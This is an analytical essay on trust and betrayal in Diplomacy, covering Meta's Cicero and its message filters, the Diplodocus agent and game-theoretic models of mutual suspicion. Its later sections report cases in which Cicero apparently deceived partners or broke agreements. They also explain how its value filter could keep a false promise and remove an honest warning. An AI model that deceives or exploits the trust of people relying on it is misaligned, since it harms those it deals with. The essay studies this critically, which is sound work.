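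Cicero's value function may underestimate the consequences of breaking a promise. It doesn't take messages as input, so it gives a position after an attack the same value whether or not Cicero had promised peace, and it leaves out any extra anger the victim feels about the broken promise. Gu and colleagues noticed a possible consequence of this when they used Cicero to advise human players. When a player wanted to ally with a neighbour, Cicero sometimes recommended moves that the neighbour would consider hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice reflected the moves Cicero rated highly more than the player's intentions.

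*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, played against Diplodocus, the no-press agent that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built with the same method. Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early in the game, Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. But then it built fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they didn't need help, which he took as an offer to cooperate. When he began working with it and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

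Diplodocus may not have planned the attack when it offered support. It chooses its orders again each turn, so helping Austria could have been its best move until Austria left an opening. Zijlstra would have needed to be just as cautious either way, because Diplodocus would keep supporting Austria only while doing so benefited Diplodocus.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 no-press games between people. With λ at 0.1, it predicted the orders of individual units about as accurately as imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. Planning with no anchor played strongly but predicted people's orders much less accurately. An agent trained entirely by self-play was even worse at prediction, getting only 29.1% of orders right.

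The test shows that piKL can take players' interests into account without losing accuracy overall. It doesn't show how well piKL predicts who will keep a promise, because the players couldn't talk to each other. Most orders in a game aren't betrayals, so an agent could predict most orders correctly and still miss the few betrayals, which matter most.

The league games provide some evidence that conversation helped Cicero match its orders to other players'. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated, with one supporting a move that the other actually made. This happened 2.6 times a game with Cicero's final orders and would have happened 2.1 times with its initial ones. The human players coordinated 3.5 times a game. The count covers only agreements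 to help with a move, so it doesn't include promises to stay away.

Later agents have mostly aimed to play well with less specialised training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) names two of them, Richelieu, which improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which adapts a language model with a little further training. The paper's framework lets general-purpose language models play without any training for the game.

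Cicero's forecasts cover only the current turn. Suppose Cicero plays England in Norman's exchange, where France promises support into Belgium in the fall in return for an empty Channel. In the spring, the promise can affect Cicero's forecast of France's moves that turn, but not the value Cicero gives the resulting position, because the value function has no information about promises. Cicero might agree to the exchange because it rates the spring moves highly, but it wouldn't count the promised support in their favor. In the fall, the promise is still part of the conversation, so it can affect the anchor and raise the predicted probability that France will give the support.

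## Reasoning about whether others doubt you

England has to predict what France will do and consider whether France believes England's promise. An England that intends to keep its promise but expects France to doubt it has a reason to enter the Channel, because France may send its fleet there to protect Brest. England therefore needs a second-order belief, a belief about what another player believes.

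### How an honest England ends up in the Channel

Take the Channel payoffs with t = 2, where a player should stay out if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. England means well, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that France does too. Otherwise, France will enter the Channel whatever England does. But England also thinks that a well-meaning France doubts England's promise with probability 40%, and that a France with these doubts will go in to protect itself. By England's estimate, France stays out with probability

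0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

England then expects 1.44 points from staying out and 1.48 from going in, so it goes in. If England weren't worried about being doubted, it would put the chance at 80% and expect 2.4 points from staying out and 1.8 from going in. Going in becomes the better choice once the chance of being doubted passes 37.5%.

The worry can go a level further. Suppose France means well and is sure that England does too. If France works through England's calculation, it sees that England will go in for fear of being doubted, so France should go in as well. If England thinks that one in ten trusting Frances would reason this way, its estimate of the chance that France stays out falls from 48% to 43%. France may then wonder whether England has taken this into account.

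If both players meant well, their units bounce, and each player has more reason to doubt the other on the next turn because it has seen the other break its promise.

### Schelling's burglar

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether the fear of being attacked first can reinforce itself when both sides are rational. In the book version (Schelling, 1980), a man goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

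Schelling first writes the chance of an attack as a series. Let P₁ be the chance that the other side really wants to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks you really want to, P₃ the chance that it thinks you think it wants to, and so on. The overall chance of an attack is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

With P₁ = 0.2 and P₂ = 0.4, the formula gives England an estimated 52% chance that France goes in. Schelling objects that nothing generates the formula's later terms. England would have to guess each one separately, and would stop when it ran out of time or patience.

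He therefore tried assuming that both players know how likely each is to attack for reasons of its own, such as real hostility or a mistake, and that each knows the other knows. The payoffs in his example are the same as the Channel payoffs at t = 2, on a different scale. Suppose each player has a 20% chance of going in regardless. Each still does better by choosing to stay out, and each can see that this is true of the other, so neither has to fear a pre-emptive move and the fears don't multiply. The peace breaks down only if the chance for one of the players passes 50%, and then both go in for certain.

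On this account, England's 40% comes from not knowing what France believes, and can't come from reasoning about a risk that both players understand. Schelling remarks that if the man and the burglar could talk and check each other's understanding, they could agree not to shoot and neither would want to cheat, provided both still understood both risks.

Fear does build up if it makes people more likely to shoot, as it might when they are nervous. Schelling shows that calculating players can behave in much the same way when they depend on imperfect warnings. A more sensitive warning system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can start a war. When one side becomes more dangerous, the other usually does best to make its own system more sensitive, which makes it more dangerous too. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither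 can observe how much evidence the other requires. In Diplomacy, the warnings might be a hint from Germany or an evasive answer about a fleet. If France acts on every such warning, it will sometimes attack a neighbour that meant it no harm.

### When nobody knows how tempted the others are

Schelling's reassuring result depends on both players having the same clear preference for peace, apart from the known risks. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) study players who would gain different amounts by attacking and know only their own gain. Fear can then spread through the whole population.

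For example, take the Channel payoffs and suppose each player's t is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 3.1, and both players know this. Players with t above 3 go in whatever they expect the other to do. Only 9% of possible opponents are like this, but that is enough to make a player with t = 2.95 go in too, because that player needs to be 95% sure that the other will stay out. Once such players also go in, staying out is riskier for everyone else.

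| Round of reasoning | Players who go in | Share of all players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t above 3 | 9% |
| 1 | t above 2.90 | 18% |
| 2 | t above 2.78 | 29% |
| 3 | t above 2.59 | 47% |
| 4 | t above 2.12 | 89% |
| 5 | everyone | 100% |

Fear spreads from one end of the range to the other through the players in the middle. If the same 9% had t = 3.1 and everyone else had t = 2, the reasoning would stop at once, because a 91% chance of peace is more than enough for a player with t = 2.

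Talk can sometimes halt the spread of doubt, even though every player wants to be trusted. In an equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, the most peaceful and the most aggressive players send a friendly message, and players in between send a hostile one. If both messages are hostile, both players keep the peace, since each knows the other isn't one of the most aggressive. If the messages differ, both attack. If both are friendly, a peaceful player risks trusting the other, who can't be one of the players in between. Those players send the hostile message because it lets them know for certain what the other side will do. This works only if very aggressive players are rare.

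### Stopping after a few steps

Level-k models assume that each player stops the chain of reasoning after a fixed number of steps. They need three inputs: the payoffs, a simple rule for how a level-0 player acts, and an estimate of how many people reason at each level. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on, so predicting what a level-k player will do takes only k best-reply calculations. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels. The basic model describes how people play an unfamiliar game for the first time, so it doesn't include learning from earlier turns.

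In games without messages, researchers usually assume that a level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player in the Channel therefore sees a 50% chance that the other stays out. With t = 2.5, it would need a 67% chance to stay out itself, so it goes in, as does every higher level. With t = 2, it is exactly indifferent. With t = 1.5, the threshold is 40%, so level 1 and every higher level stay out. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) shows that in simple games of this kind all the higher levels settle on the same equilibrium. With messages, the starting point can instead be a truthful sender and a believing receiver, as in Crawford's model of lying, and a promise then keeps every level out whenever t is below 3.

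Whether thinking further ahead makes a player more suspicious depends on their initial guess. If England starts by assuming a 48% chance that France stays out, every further step of reasoning leads to both players going in, whereas starting from 52% leads to both staying out. Two players who reason equally deeply can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

People seem to take only a few steps when reasoning about what others are thinking. Crawford and colleagues describe contests in which more than 7,500 newspaper readers guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to the guess closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned without limit, everyone would guess 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player expects 22 and guesses 15. The readers' guesses clustered around those numbers.

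*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, used two-player games, in which each player has to think about one particular opponent. The 88 participants each played 16 games without learning the results. According to the survey by Crawford and colleagues, 43 participants matched a single rule exactly in at least seven games. Of those 43, twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight followed the equilibrium. The other participants were harder to classify, and a later check left 33 of the 88 without a clear type.

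The survey gives two reasons not to treat a level as a fixed trait that England could learn about France. In one experiment, people's levels in two different games were only weakly related. In another, people stated beliefs that fitted level 2, as though they expected a level-1 opponent, but mostly acted like level-1 players. France might tell England that it expects to be doubted and still write its orders without taking that into account. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop reasoning early because they expect others to, not because they can't reason further, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

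The limits may be different for language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that people stop reasoning early even with plenty of time and writing materials, and argues that language models are limited by their computing budget, the length of text they can handle and the structure of their training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses games that can measure up to ten levels of reasoning in four language models, and warns that a higher-level agent can exploit a lower-level one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a language model stays at the same level throughout a repeated game, where people would adjust.

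### Keeping track of what others believe

A player who meets France every turn can do more than guess its level. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes a method for such cases, the interactive POMDP, developed by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem for a single agent that can't observe everything relevant. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities when it observes something, and chooses the action with the best expected results over time. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about other agents' beliefs, including what they believe about its own beliefs.

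To use the method, England needs the possible orders and their effects, its own payoffs, and what each player will observe. It also needs a probability for each kind of France it might be facing. A kind is defined by what France wants and what France believes. After each turn, England first updates these probabilities based on how likely each kind was to give the order France gave. It then works out what each kind would have learned from watching England, and revises the beliefs it attributes to that kind.

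In a slightly changed version of the example, France does what is expected of its kind nine times in ten. England stays out in spring despite its fears, and France goes in. For simplicity, the same choice comes up again next turn.

| Kind of France | Before spring | After France goes in | Stays out next turn, if its beliefs haven't changed | Stays out next turn, after seeing England stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
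| Means well, trusts England | 48% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Means well, doubts England | 32% | 56% | 10% | 90% |
| Hostile | 20% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| England's overall forecast | | | 17% | 62% |

If England updates only its view of France, it concludes that France will probably come in again, and goes in itself. If it also considers what France has just seen, it stays out. A doubting France might have given England a 30% chance of being reliable and thought that an unreliable England would stay out one time in five, making the overall chance of England staying out 44%. Having seen England stay out, France should raise that chance to 75%, well above the 50% it needs to stay out itself.

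England scored only about 0.03 points less on average by staying out in spring than by going in. An agent that plans ahead in this way can count the effect on France's trust as a benefit of the move. But the table leaves out the possibility that France now expects England to retaliate for the intrusion. To allow for that, England would need a belief about what France thinks England concluded, which is one level higher.

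Each added level of reasoning makes the calculation much larger. To predict what France will do, England has to solve France's planning problem, which includes a model of England. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the full range of beliefs with a sample at every level. This makes the beliefs manageable but doesn't reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare. Another method does reduce the number of plans, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that the size of that method's beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans. Diplomacy would be hard even with crude categories, because sorting each of six opponents into one of three kinds gives 729 combinations, before counting any opponent's beliefs about the other five. Cicero avoids nested beliefs by including itself among the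 players it forecasts, which gives it a rough idea of what a partner expects from it.

### Where the doubt comes from

For a single turn, England needs only the overall chance that France doubts it. To reduce that chance, it helps to know the reason.

If France remembers that England broke a promise, it will doubt England's reliability, and further assurances will do little to help because an unreliable England would give them too. England also has to judge what France knows. If France never heard that England broke a promise to Russia, England could be defending itself against a suspicion that France doesn't have.

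A tempting position can make France doubt a neighbour with a perfect record. Suppose England's real t is 2 and England thinks there is a 60% chance that France stays out. England will then stay out too. But if France thinks England's t is 2.5, it will assume England needs a 67% chance to stay out, and will expect England to go in. England may not even have noticed the opening that worries France, so it may see a French fleet moving to cover Brest as a sign of hostility.

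Rumours can cause doubt without any change on the board. Baliga and Sjöström add a third party to their model, an extremist who knows how aggressive one of the two players is and wants that player to attack. Even though everyone knows what the extremist wants, a provocative public message makes both players more aggressive, because each expects the other to react and so cannot safely ignore it. Silence is also harmful in this model. The extremist keeps quiet when the player is either already bound to attack or too peaceful to be provoked, and the opponent has to allow for the first possibility.

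Germany can do something similar to England and France, who both know that it would benefit from a war between them. The difference is that in private press Germany can tell each of them a separate story. England may then doubt that France trusts it merely because it saw France and Germany talking. If England asks France what Germany said, it hears France's version, but at least France learns that England has heard something too.

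France may also believe that England is sincere but worry that it will change its mind, because England has several more conversations before writing its orders. If France puts the chance of a change at 30%, it can't be more than 70% confident that England will keep its promise, however honest England seems. That is enough at t = 2, but France needs 83% if its own t is 2.8. Proof of England's sincerity wouldn't help, but France would be safer if England could no longer attack.

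### A withdrawal from the Channel

England can't show France its next order, but France can see the position that earlier orders produced. Suppose it is spring in a later year, with an English fleet in the Channel and a French fleet in Brest. England wants to use its fleet in Scandinavia, and France wants to send its own against Italy, but France won't leave Brest open while the English fleet is next to it. England promises peace and moves its fleet to the North Sea.

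If England has no other unit near Brest, it can't capture the port in the fall. France can therefore send its fleet away that turn even if it thinks England is lying. Schelling argues that a player may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the other side in this way, or by paying to improve the other side's defences. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. England could likewise encourage France to keep an army in Paris that could cover Brest.

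Such steps also make England itself more willing to stay out. In the opening example, England thought there was a 48% chance that France would stay out, just below the 50% it needed. If a French army in Paris lowers England's t from 2 to 1.5, England needs only 40%, so it will stay out, and France can see why.

France may also learn something about England's intentions from the withdrawal, and those intentions matter in later years, when the fleet could return. According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Leaving the Channel is such a risk, because a French fleet could enter it and threaten London.

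The trust threshold shows why a player's willingness to take a risk is informative. Suppose France knows that England stayed out despite putting the chance of French cooperation at only 55%. Considering that turn alone, staying out makes sense only if England's t is about 2.2 or less. If England had been certain that France would cooperate, it would have stayed out even with t = 2.9, so France would have learned much less. France therefore needs to know how much England doubted it to judge how much England's restraint reveals.

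### When a patient betrayer can copy the signal

A treacherous England that withdraws gives up the chance to take Brest this year. If capturing Brest now is worth 1, that chance is worth q, the probability that France leaves Brest open this year. Suppose that after a withdrawal, France will leave Brest open next year with probability 90%, and that capturing it then is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so England will withdraw and attack next year if q is below 72%.

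If France is already trusting, with q at 90%, only an honest England would withdraw, so withdrawing is strong evidence of honesty. If France is wary, with q at 30%, a treacherous England loses very little by withdrawing, so both kinds withdraw and France learns nothing, just when it most needs to know which kind it faces. France is still safe from that fleet in the fall, but it shouldn't treat the withdrawal as a reason to leave Brest open once the fleet returns to the Channel, supposedly on its way to Belgium.

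Treacherous players may differ in patience. If France initially thinks there is a 50% chance that England is honest, and only a quarter of treacherous players would wait, a withdrawal raises that chance to 80%. England can make a withdrawal less attractive for treacherous players to imitate by choosing a move that takes longer to undo. If the fleet goes so far north that it can't attack Brest for two years, the expected value of the later attack falls to 0.58. England can also build armies instead of fleets, since an English army can't reach Brest unless a fleet carries it.

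*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reports strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This is evidence that costly signals build trust, but not that they build enough to secure peace on a given turn. The recipient's attitude also matters. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which the people most likely to change their beliefs in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least. A France convinced of England's hostility may see the withdrawal as a trick, and would have a reasonable argument for that view.

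Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that merely keeping up a cooperative story can reassure others, because a hostile player has to give something up to do so. If England wants German help against France, for example, it has to tell Germany its plan, and Germany might tell France. The longer England goes without asking anyone for help, the less likely it is to be preparing an attack that requires it.

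### Starting small

Two players can begin with agreements that expose them only slightly, rather than with one large gesture. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy and the two decide together how much is at stake. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and untrustworthy players reveal themselves quickly. Trustworthy players can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

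The rate of growth matters because a betrayer can wait for the stakes to rise. Suppose England and France play the Channel game each turn with all the payoffs multiplied by a stake, which grows by a factor r from one turn to the next. A treacherous England has t = 10, and after a breach both players go in. By striking now instead of next turn, it gains 7 points times the present stake and loses 9 points times the next one. If δ is the value today of a point next turn, England strikes at once when

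δr < 7/9.

With δ = 1/2, this holds as long as the stake grows by less than 56% a turn. At 50% growth, a treacherous England attacks on the first turn, so France discovers the treachery while it has little to lose. If the stake doubles every turn, a treacherous England cooperates at first and waits to attack.

Suppose France has t = 2 and thinks there is only a 30% chance that England is reliable. At full stakes, France would average 0.4 points less by trusting England for one turn than by going in. At a tenth of the stakes, it would average only 0.04 points less. In return, France can cooperate on all later turns if England turns out to be reliable, and this chance is worth about 0.16 points on average if the stakes grow by 50% each turn and δ is the same. The drawback is that the players need six turns, or three game years, to reach full stakes at that rate. They can't jump to full stakes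 after one good turn, because a treacherous England that expected the jump would have behaved well too.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, studied a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which participants could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. They assumed that some people cooperate if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too, and their analysis favours making the second-round stakes larger than the first, but not too much larger. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *One Step at a Time*, compared three ways of reaching high stakes in groups that had to coordinate their contributions. Some groups started at high stakes, some jumped to them after a few periods at low stakes, and some approached them gradually. The gradual groups coordinated best once the stakes were high.

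England and France might begin with an arranged bounce in the Channel, which needs almost no trust. They could then leave the Channel empty, with France keeping an army next to Brest at first and moving it away later. But they have only partial control over these steps. A supply centre is either open to attack or it isn't, and a German advance may force France to send the army east years before it had planned to rely on England. France then has much more to lose within a single turn, and if England has been waiting for an opening, it can attack.

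## Choosing what to say when you may not be believed

England can also write to France to try to ease its doubts, though France may not believe the message. In the exchange that Bakhtin and colleagues use to illustrate Cicero, France turns down a bounce in the Channel, and Cicero, playing England, replies that it will move to the North Sea instead.

Before Cicero writes a reply, its planning module uses piKL to forecast the other players' moves. The module chooses the North Sea for the London fleet and the Mid-Atlantic as the French fleet's likely move. The language model writes possible replies based on both moves. Cicero discards those that fail its filters and sends one of the rest.

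### Attaching plans to human messages

Cicero passes its language model a set of orders, called an intent, for both the sender and the recipient of a message. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders the two players would most likely give, on this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more.

The language model had to learn from human games what people write when they have a given plan. The records of those games contain messages and orders but not plans, so the researchers had to infer an intent for each message.

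Cicero's training data could have paired each message with the orders that the players went on to give, but some players lie. If France promises to stay out of the Channel and then goes in, pairing that promise with the order to go in would teach the language model that players who plan to enter the Channel say they will stay out. Cicero would then have learned to lie whenever it planned an attack. Other players mean what they write but change their plans after a later conversation, which would cause the same confusion.

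To deal with lies, the researchers trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns they judged truthful. To identify these, they had a language model estimate how likely one player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This probably misses lies that the victim never noticed, and it may drop some honest changes of mind that looked like lies.

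To deal with changes of plan, the researchers showed this model the conversation only up to the message in question, then added invented messages in which each player told the other that it had entered the agreed orders. The model therefore predicted what the players would do if the conversation had ended there in agreement. A false promise to stay out of the Channel is now labelled with the intent of staying out, so the language model learns what the promise means instead of associating it with the liar's actual move.

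The researchers checked the method on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand. For example, they labelled a request to move Munich to Burgundy with that order. A basic version of the model predicted the labelled orders 77% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations, to 93% when they added the invented agreements, and to 97% when they added the restriction to truthful turns. That last step corrected only about eight messages.

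### Why Cicero writes from its real orders

During a game, the planning module gives the language model an intent, which consists of the orders that Cicero means to play at that moment. Cicero could easily be made to lie by changing this step. If the module chose to send the English fleet into the Channel but gave the language model an intent in which the fleet stays out, the model would write a fluent false promise.

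Bakhtin and colleagues say that telling other players the moves Cicero really plans to make keeps it as honest as possible and best able to coordinate. If Cicero told France about a false move, France couldn't support the real one.

The recipient's half of the intent is more like a proposal. Cicero considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely ones, both in its forecast for the recipient and in a model of what people would discuss at that point in the conversation. Of these, it picks the orders that are best for itself.

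Suppose Cicero predicts a 60% chance that the French fleet in Brest moves to the Mid-Atlantic, a 30% chance that it moves to Picardy, a 7% chance that it stays in Brest and a 3% chance that it enters the Channel. The cut-off is 6%, so Cicero could suggest staying in Brest, if people would plausibly suggest that too, but it wouldn't suggest entering the Channel. Because the forecast takes account of France's interests, Cicero tends to ask for moves that France has some reason to make, which also makes France's agreement easier to believe.

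Two expert players from the research team rated messages in 126 situations they had picked from human games as interesting. They didn't know which version of the language model had written each message. They judged 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the model received the intent, compared with 83% when it received only the board and the conversation, and 76% when it received only the conversation. They rated single messages before filtering, so the ratings don't show how consistent Cicero is over a whole game.

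If Cicero writes its messages from its real orders, it could warn the player it plans to attack, for example by telling France about its plan to take Brest. The language model also has few such messages to learn from, because people seldom announce their attacks to the victim.

### What each partner expects of Cicero

To judge how France will react to a message, Cicero estimates what France expects. It does this with a separate forecast for each partner, which predicts both Cicero's orders and the partner's without using conversations the partner hasn't seen.

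Cicero's real plan comes from a later calculation, so it can differ from what France expects. Take the Channel with t = 4, after friendly talks between Cicero, as England, and France. In the earlier example with λ at 1 point, piKL gave each player a 77% chance of staying out. The figure for England is Cicero's estimate of what France expects it to do. Cicero then chooses its own order against the forecast for France:

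- staying out is worth 3 × 0.77 = 2.31 points
- going in is worth 4 × 0.77 + 0.23 = 3.31 points.

Cicero therefore plans to move in, although it estimates that France thinks Cicero will probably stay out. The attack looks profitable partly because France trusts Cicero. Cicero exploits this trust, but it never decided to create it by lying.

These forecasts also treat Cicero's own λ as uncertain, because the partner doesn't know how closely Cicero will follow the conversation.

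If France has written that it no longer trusts Cicero, Cicero's imitation model can take that into account when it predicts both players' orders. Doubts that France hasn't expressed can affect the prediction only if the board or recent orders suggest them. Cicero doesn't separately estimate whether the person playing France has grown suspicious.

### Removing messages that contradict the plan

The language model sometimes writes a message that doesn't fit the intent it was given. For example, Cicero may plan to move to the North Sea but write a reply agreeing to the bounce in the Channel. One filter is meant to catch these mistakes by testing what a reader would conclude from the message.

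The filter uses a model that predicts orders from conversations to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the new message. If the message lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point, Cicero discards the message. A reply agreeing to the bounce makes a move to the North Sea look less likely, so the filter should reject it.

Bakhtin and colleagues set this threshold using 1,013 messages from five games against people. Experts had found only 20 that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also removed about 24% of the other messages, so only around one in twenty of the messages it removed contradicted the intent. It reduced the share of contradictory messages from 2.0% to about 0.9%. The 65% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 cases, and it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the threshold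 using the same messages.

Wrongly removing messages may have done little harm. An expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself found that most of the removed messages weren't clear contradictions, but they were often poor or vague, and the conversation was better without them.

The filter compares messages only with Cicero's own orders for the current turn. If Cicero promises to support France next year, or misreports what Germany told it, the filter has no order to compare with the message.

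A separate set of 16 classifiers checks for nonsense, such as wrong place names, miscounted units and replies that don't follow from the conversation. In live games, these classifiers rejected 53% of the messages the language model wrote. Some mistakes still got through, including some that an ally might take for lies. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy pointed out that the idea had been Cicero's.

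### Removing messages that give too much away

Another filter estimates how much each message would help or harm Cicero if the recipient read it. Cicero samples eight candidate messages. For each one, it adds the message to the conversation, reruns the piKL forecast of the recipient's orders, and calculates the expected score of its own planned orders against that forecast. The message can change the forecast, but Cicero's planned orders can't, because the recipient can't see them.

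A message can therefore raise Cicero's estimated score only by changing what Cicero expects the recipient to do. This gives some protection against wishful thinking. Asking France to abandon Brest for nothing doesn't score well, because piKL predicts that France will refuse.

Cicero uses this filter only when the choice of message seems to matter, which was intended to be about 15% of the time. The filter applies if the expected scores of the best and worst of the eight messages differ by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of 1.1. Cicero then drops the worst three and picks at random from the others. Bakhtin and colleagues preferred this to always sending the top-rated message because they wanted to prevent serious blunders without restricting the conversation too much.

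In 127 situations, experts compared a message the filter had kept with one it had removed. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so the filter helps, but the experts disagreed with it in more than a third of those cases.

The two filters can conflict. Suppose Cicero plans to enter the Channel with t = 4. Its order is worth 1 + 3p, where p is the chance that France stays out. The table gives made-up values of p after three possible messages.

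| Cicero's message to France | Chance France stays out | Value of entering the Channel | Which filter should object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that its fleet is entering the Channel | 30% | 1.90 | The value filter |
| Promises to stay out of the Channel | 90% | 3.70 | The contradiction filter |
| Asks about Italy's plans | 77% | 3.31 | Neither |

The honest announcement is worth 1.41 points less to Cicero than asking about Italy, because France would defend itself. The false promise is worth the most of the three messages, and the value filter would keep it because it measures only whether a message helps, not whether it is true. Honesty then depends on the language model following its intent and on another filter, which missed seven of 20 contradictions. If both work, Cicero would ask about Italy, which is consistent with its plan but leaves France unaware of the danger.

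A human player planning to attack France might stop writing to it. Cicero can't stop writing for that reason, because the model that decides whom to write to receives only the board and the conversation, not Cicero's plans. However, a separate rule prompts Cicero to write when its initial plan for the turn involves helping a partner or being helped by one.

### Promises beyond the current turn

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasons about messages only in terms of the current turn's orders and doesn't model how they might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. So when the value filter rates a false promise, it leaves out the trust that Cicero will lose once the other player discovers the lie.

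Intents do include orders for later turns, so that the language model can discuss future plans sensibly. To save time, Cicero doesn't plan these later orders but takes them from a model that imitates people. If Cicero were playing France in Norman's exchange, its promise of fall support into Belgium would reflect what people in its position tend to do. The promise would be sincere only in the weak sense that Cicero had no contrary plan. When fall arrived, Cicero would plan its orders for that turn and might find a better use for the army.

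The forum comment *There doesn't need to be a deception module or a deception neuron* raises a similar problem. An agent might sincerely say it won't stab a partner in some future situation, then do so when the situation arises. Basing every message on a real plan doesn't prevent this, because a plan for this turn can't show what the agent will want later.

Cicero was also honest because its developers designed it that way, not because it learned from being punished for lying. Honesty brought little benefit in simulations. When the researchers removed the intents and all the filters from one agent and put it in games with six ordinary Ciceros, it scored 14.5%, almost exactly the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player. The ordinary Ciceros kept no record of broken promises, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond. The developers based their case for honesty on human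 play, saying in a Reddit Q&A as MetaAI_Official that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built.

### Whether Cicero is honest

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further and said that Cicero's creators had deliberately removed its ability to lie, which overstates what the intents and filters can do.

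In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. They argued that for a commitment to be honest, the player has to mean it when making it and then keep it. They found what they thought were failures of both kinds.

Park and colleagues take their main example from a game in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The researchers call this premeditated deception.

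They also describe Cicero breaking agreements. It agreed with England to keep a zone free of units, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then stab it.

The developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, responded to such cases by saying that Cicero might change its mind about its moves after discussing them, but that it didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. This could explain the attack on Russia, since a player that comes to expect an attack may strike first even if it meant its earlier promise. But Cicero's explanation to Russia is poor evidence of why it attacked, because its intents contain orders and not reasons. The language model could have written a plausible excuse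 unrelated to the calculation behind the attack.

Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. That order is suspicious, but Cicero updates its plan with every message, so it may have dropped the attack before writing to England and returned to it later. In the fast league games, a separate machine also handled the conversation with each partner. A new message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine writing to England, so a message to England could rely on a slightly outdated plan. The promise was also conditional, and may not have contradicted any order Cicero planned for that turn.

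A log of the intent behind each message could show which of these happened, but a transcript includes only the messages and orders. If the intent behind the promise to England included the attack, the language model contradicted Cicero's plan and the filter missed it. Even if the intent didn't include the attack, England couldn't rely on the promise.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. By this definition, they don't need to show that Cicero meant to deceive anyone. Showing that Cicero's plan changed would answer the charge that it planned to deceive other players in advance, but not the broader charge that it deceived them.

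Cicero's design partly supports the wider charge. Suppose Cicero promises France to stay out of the Channel and then decides to go in. Nothing in its design makes it tell France, and if the language model does write a warning, the value filter is likely to remove it. France still believes a promise that Cicero no longer plans to keep, and Cicero takes that trust into account when it chooses to attack. A person who acted this way might not have lied in any single message, but the partner would still have reason to feel deceived.

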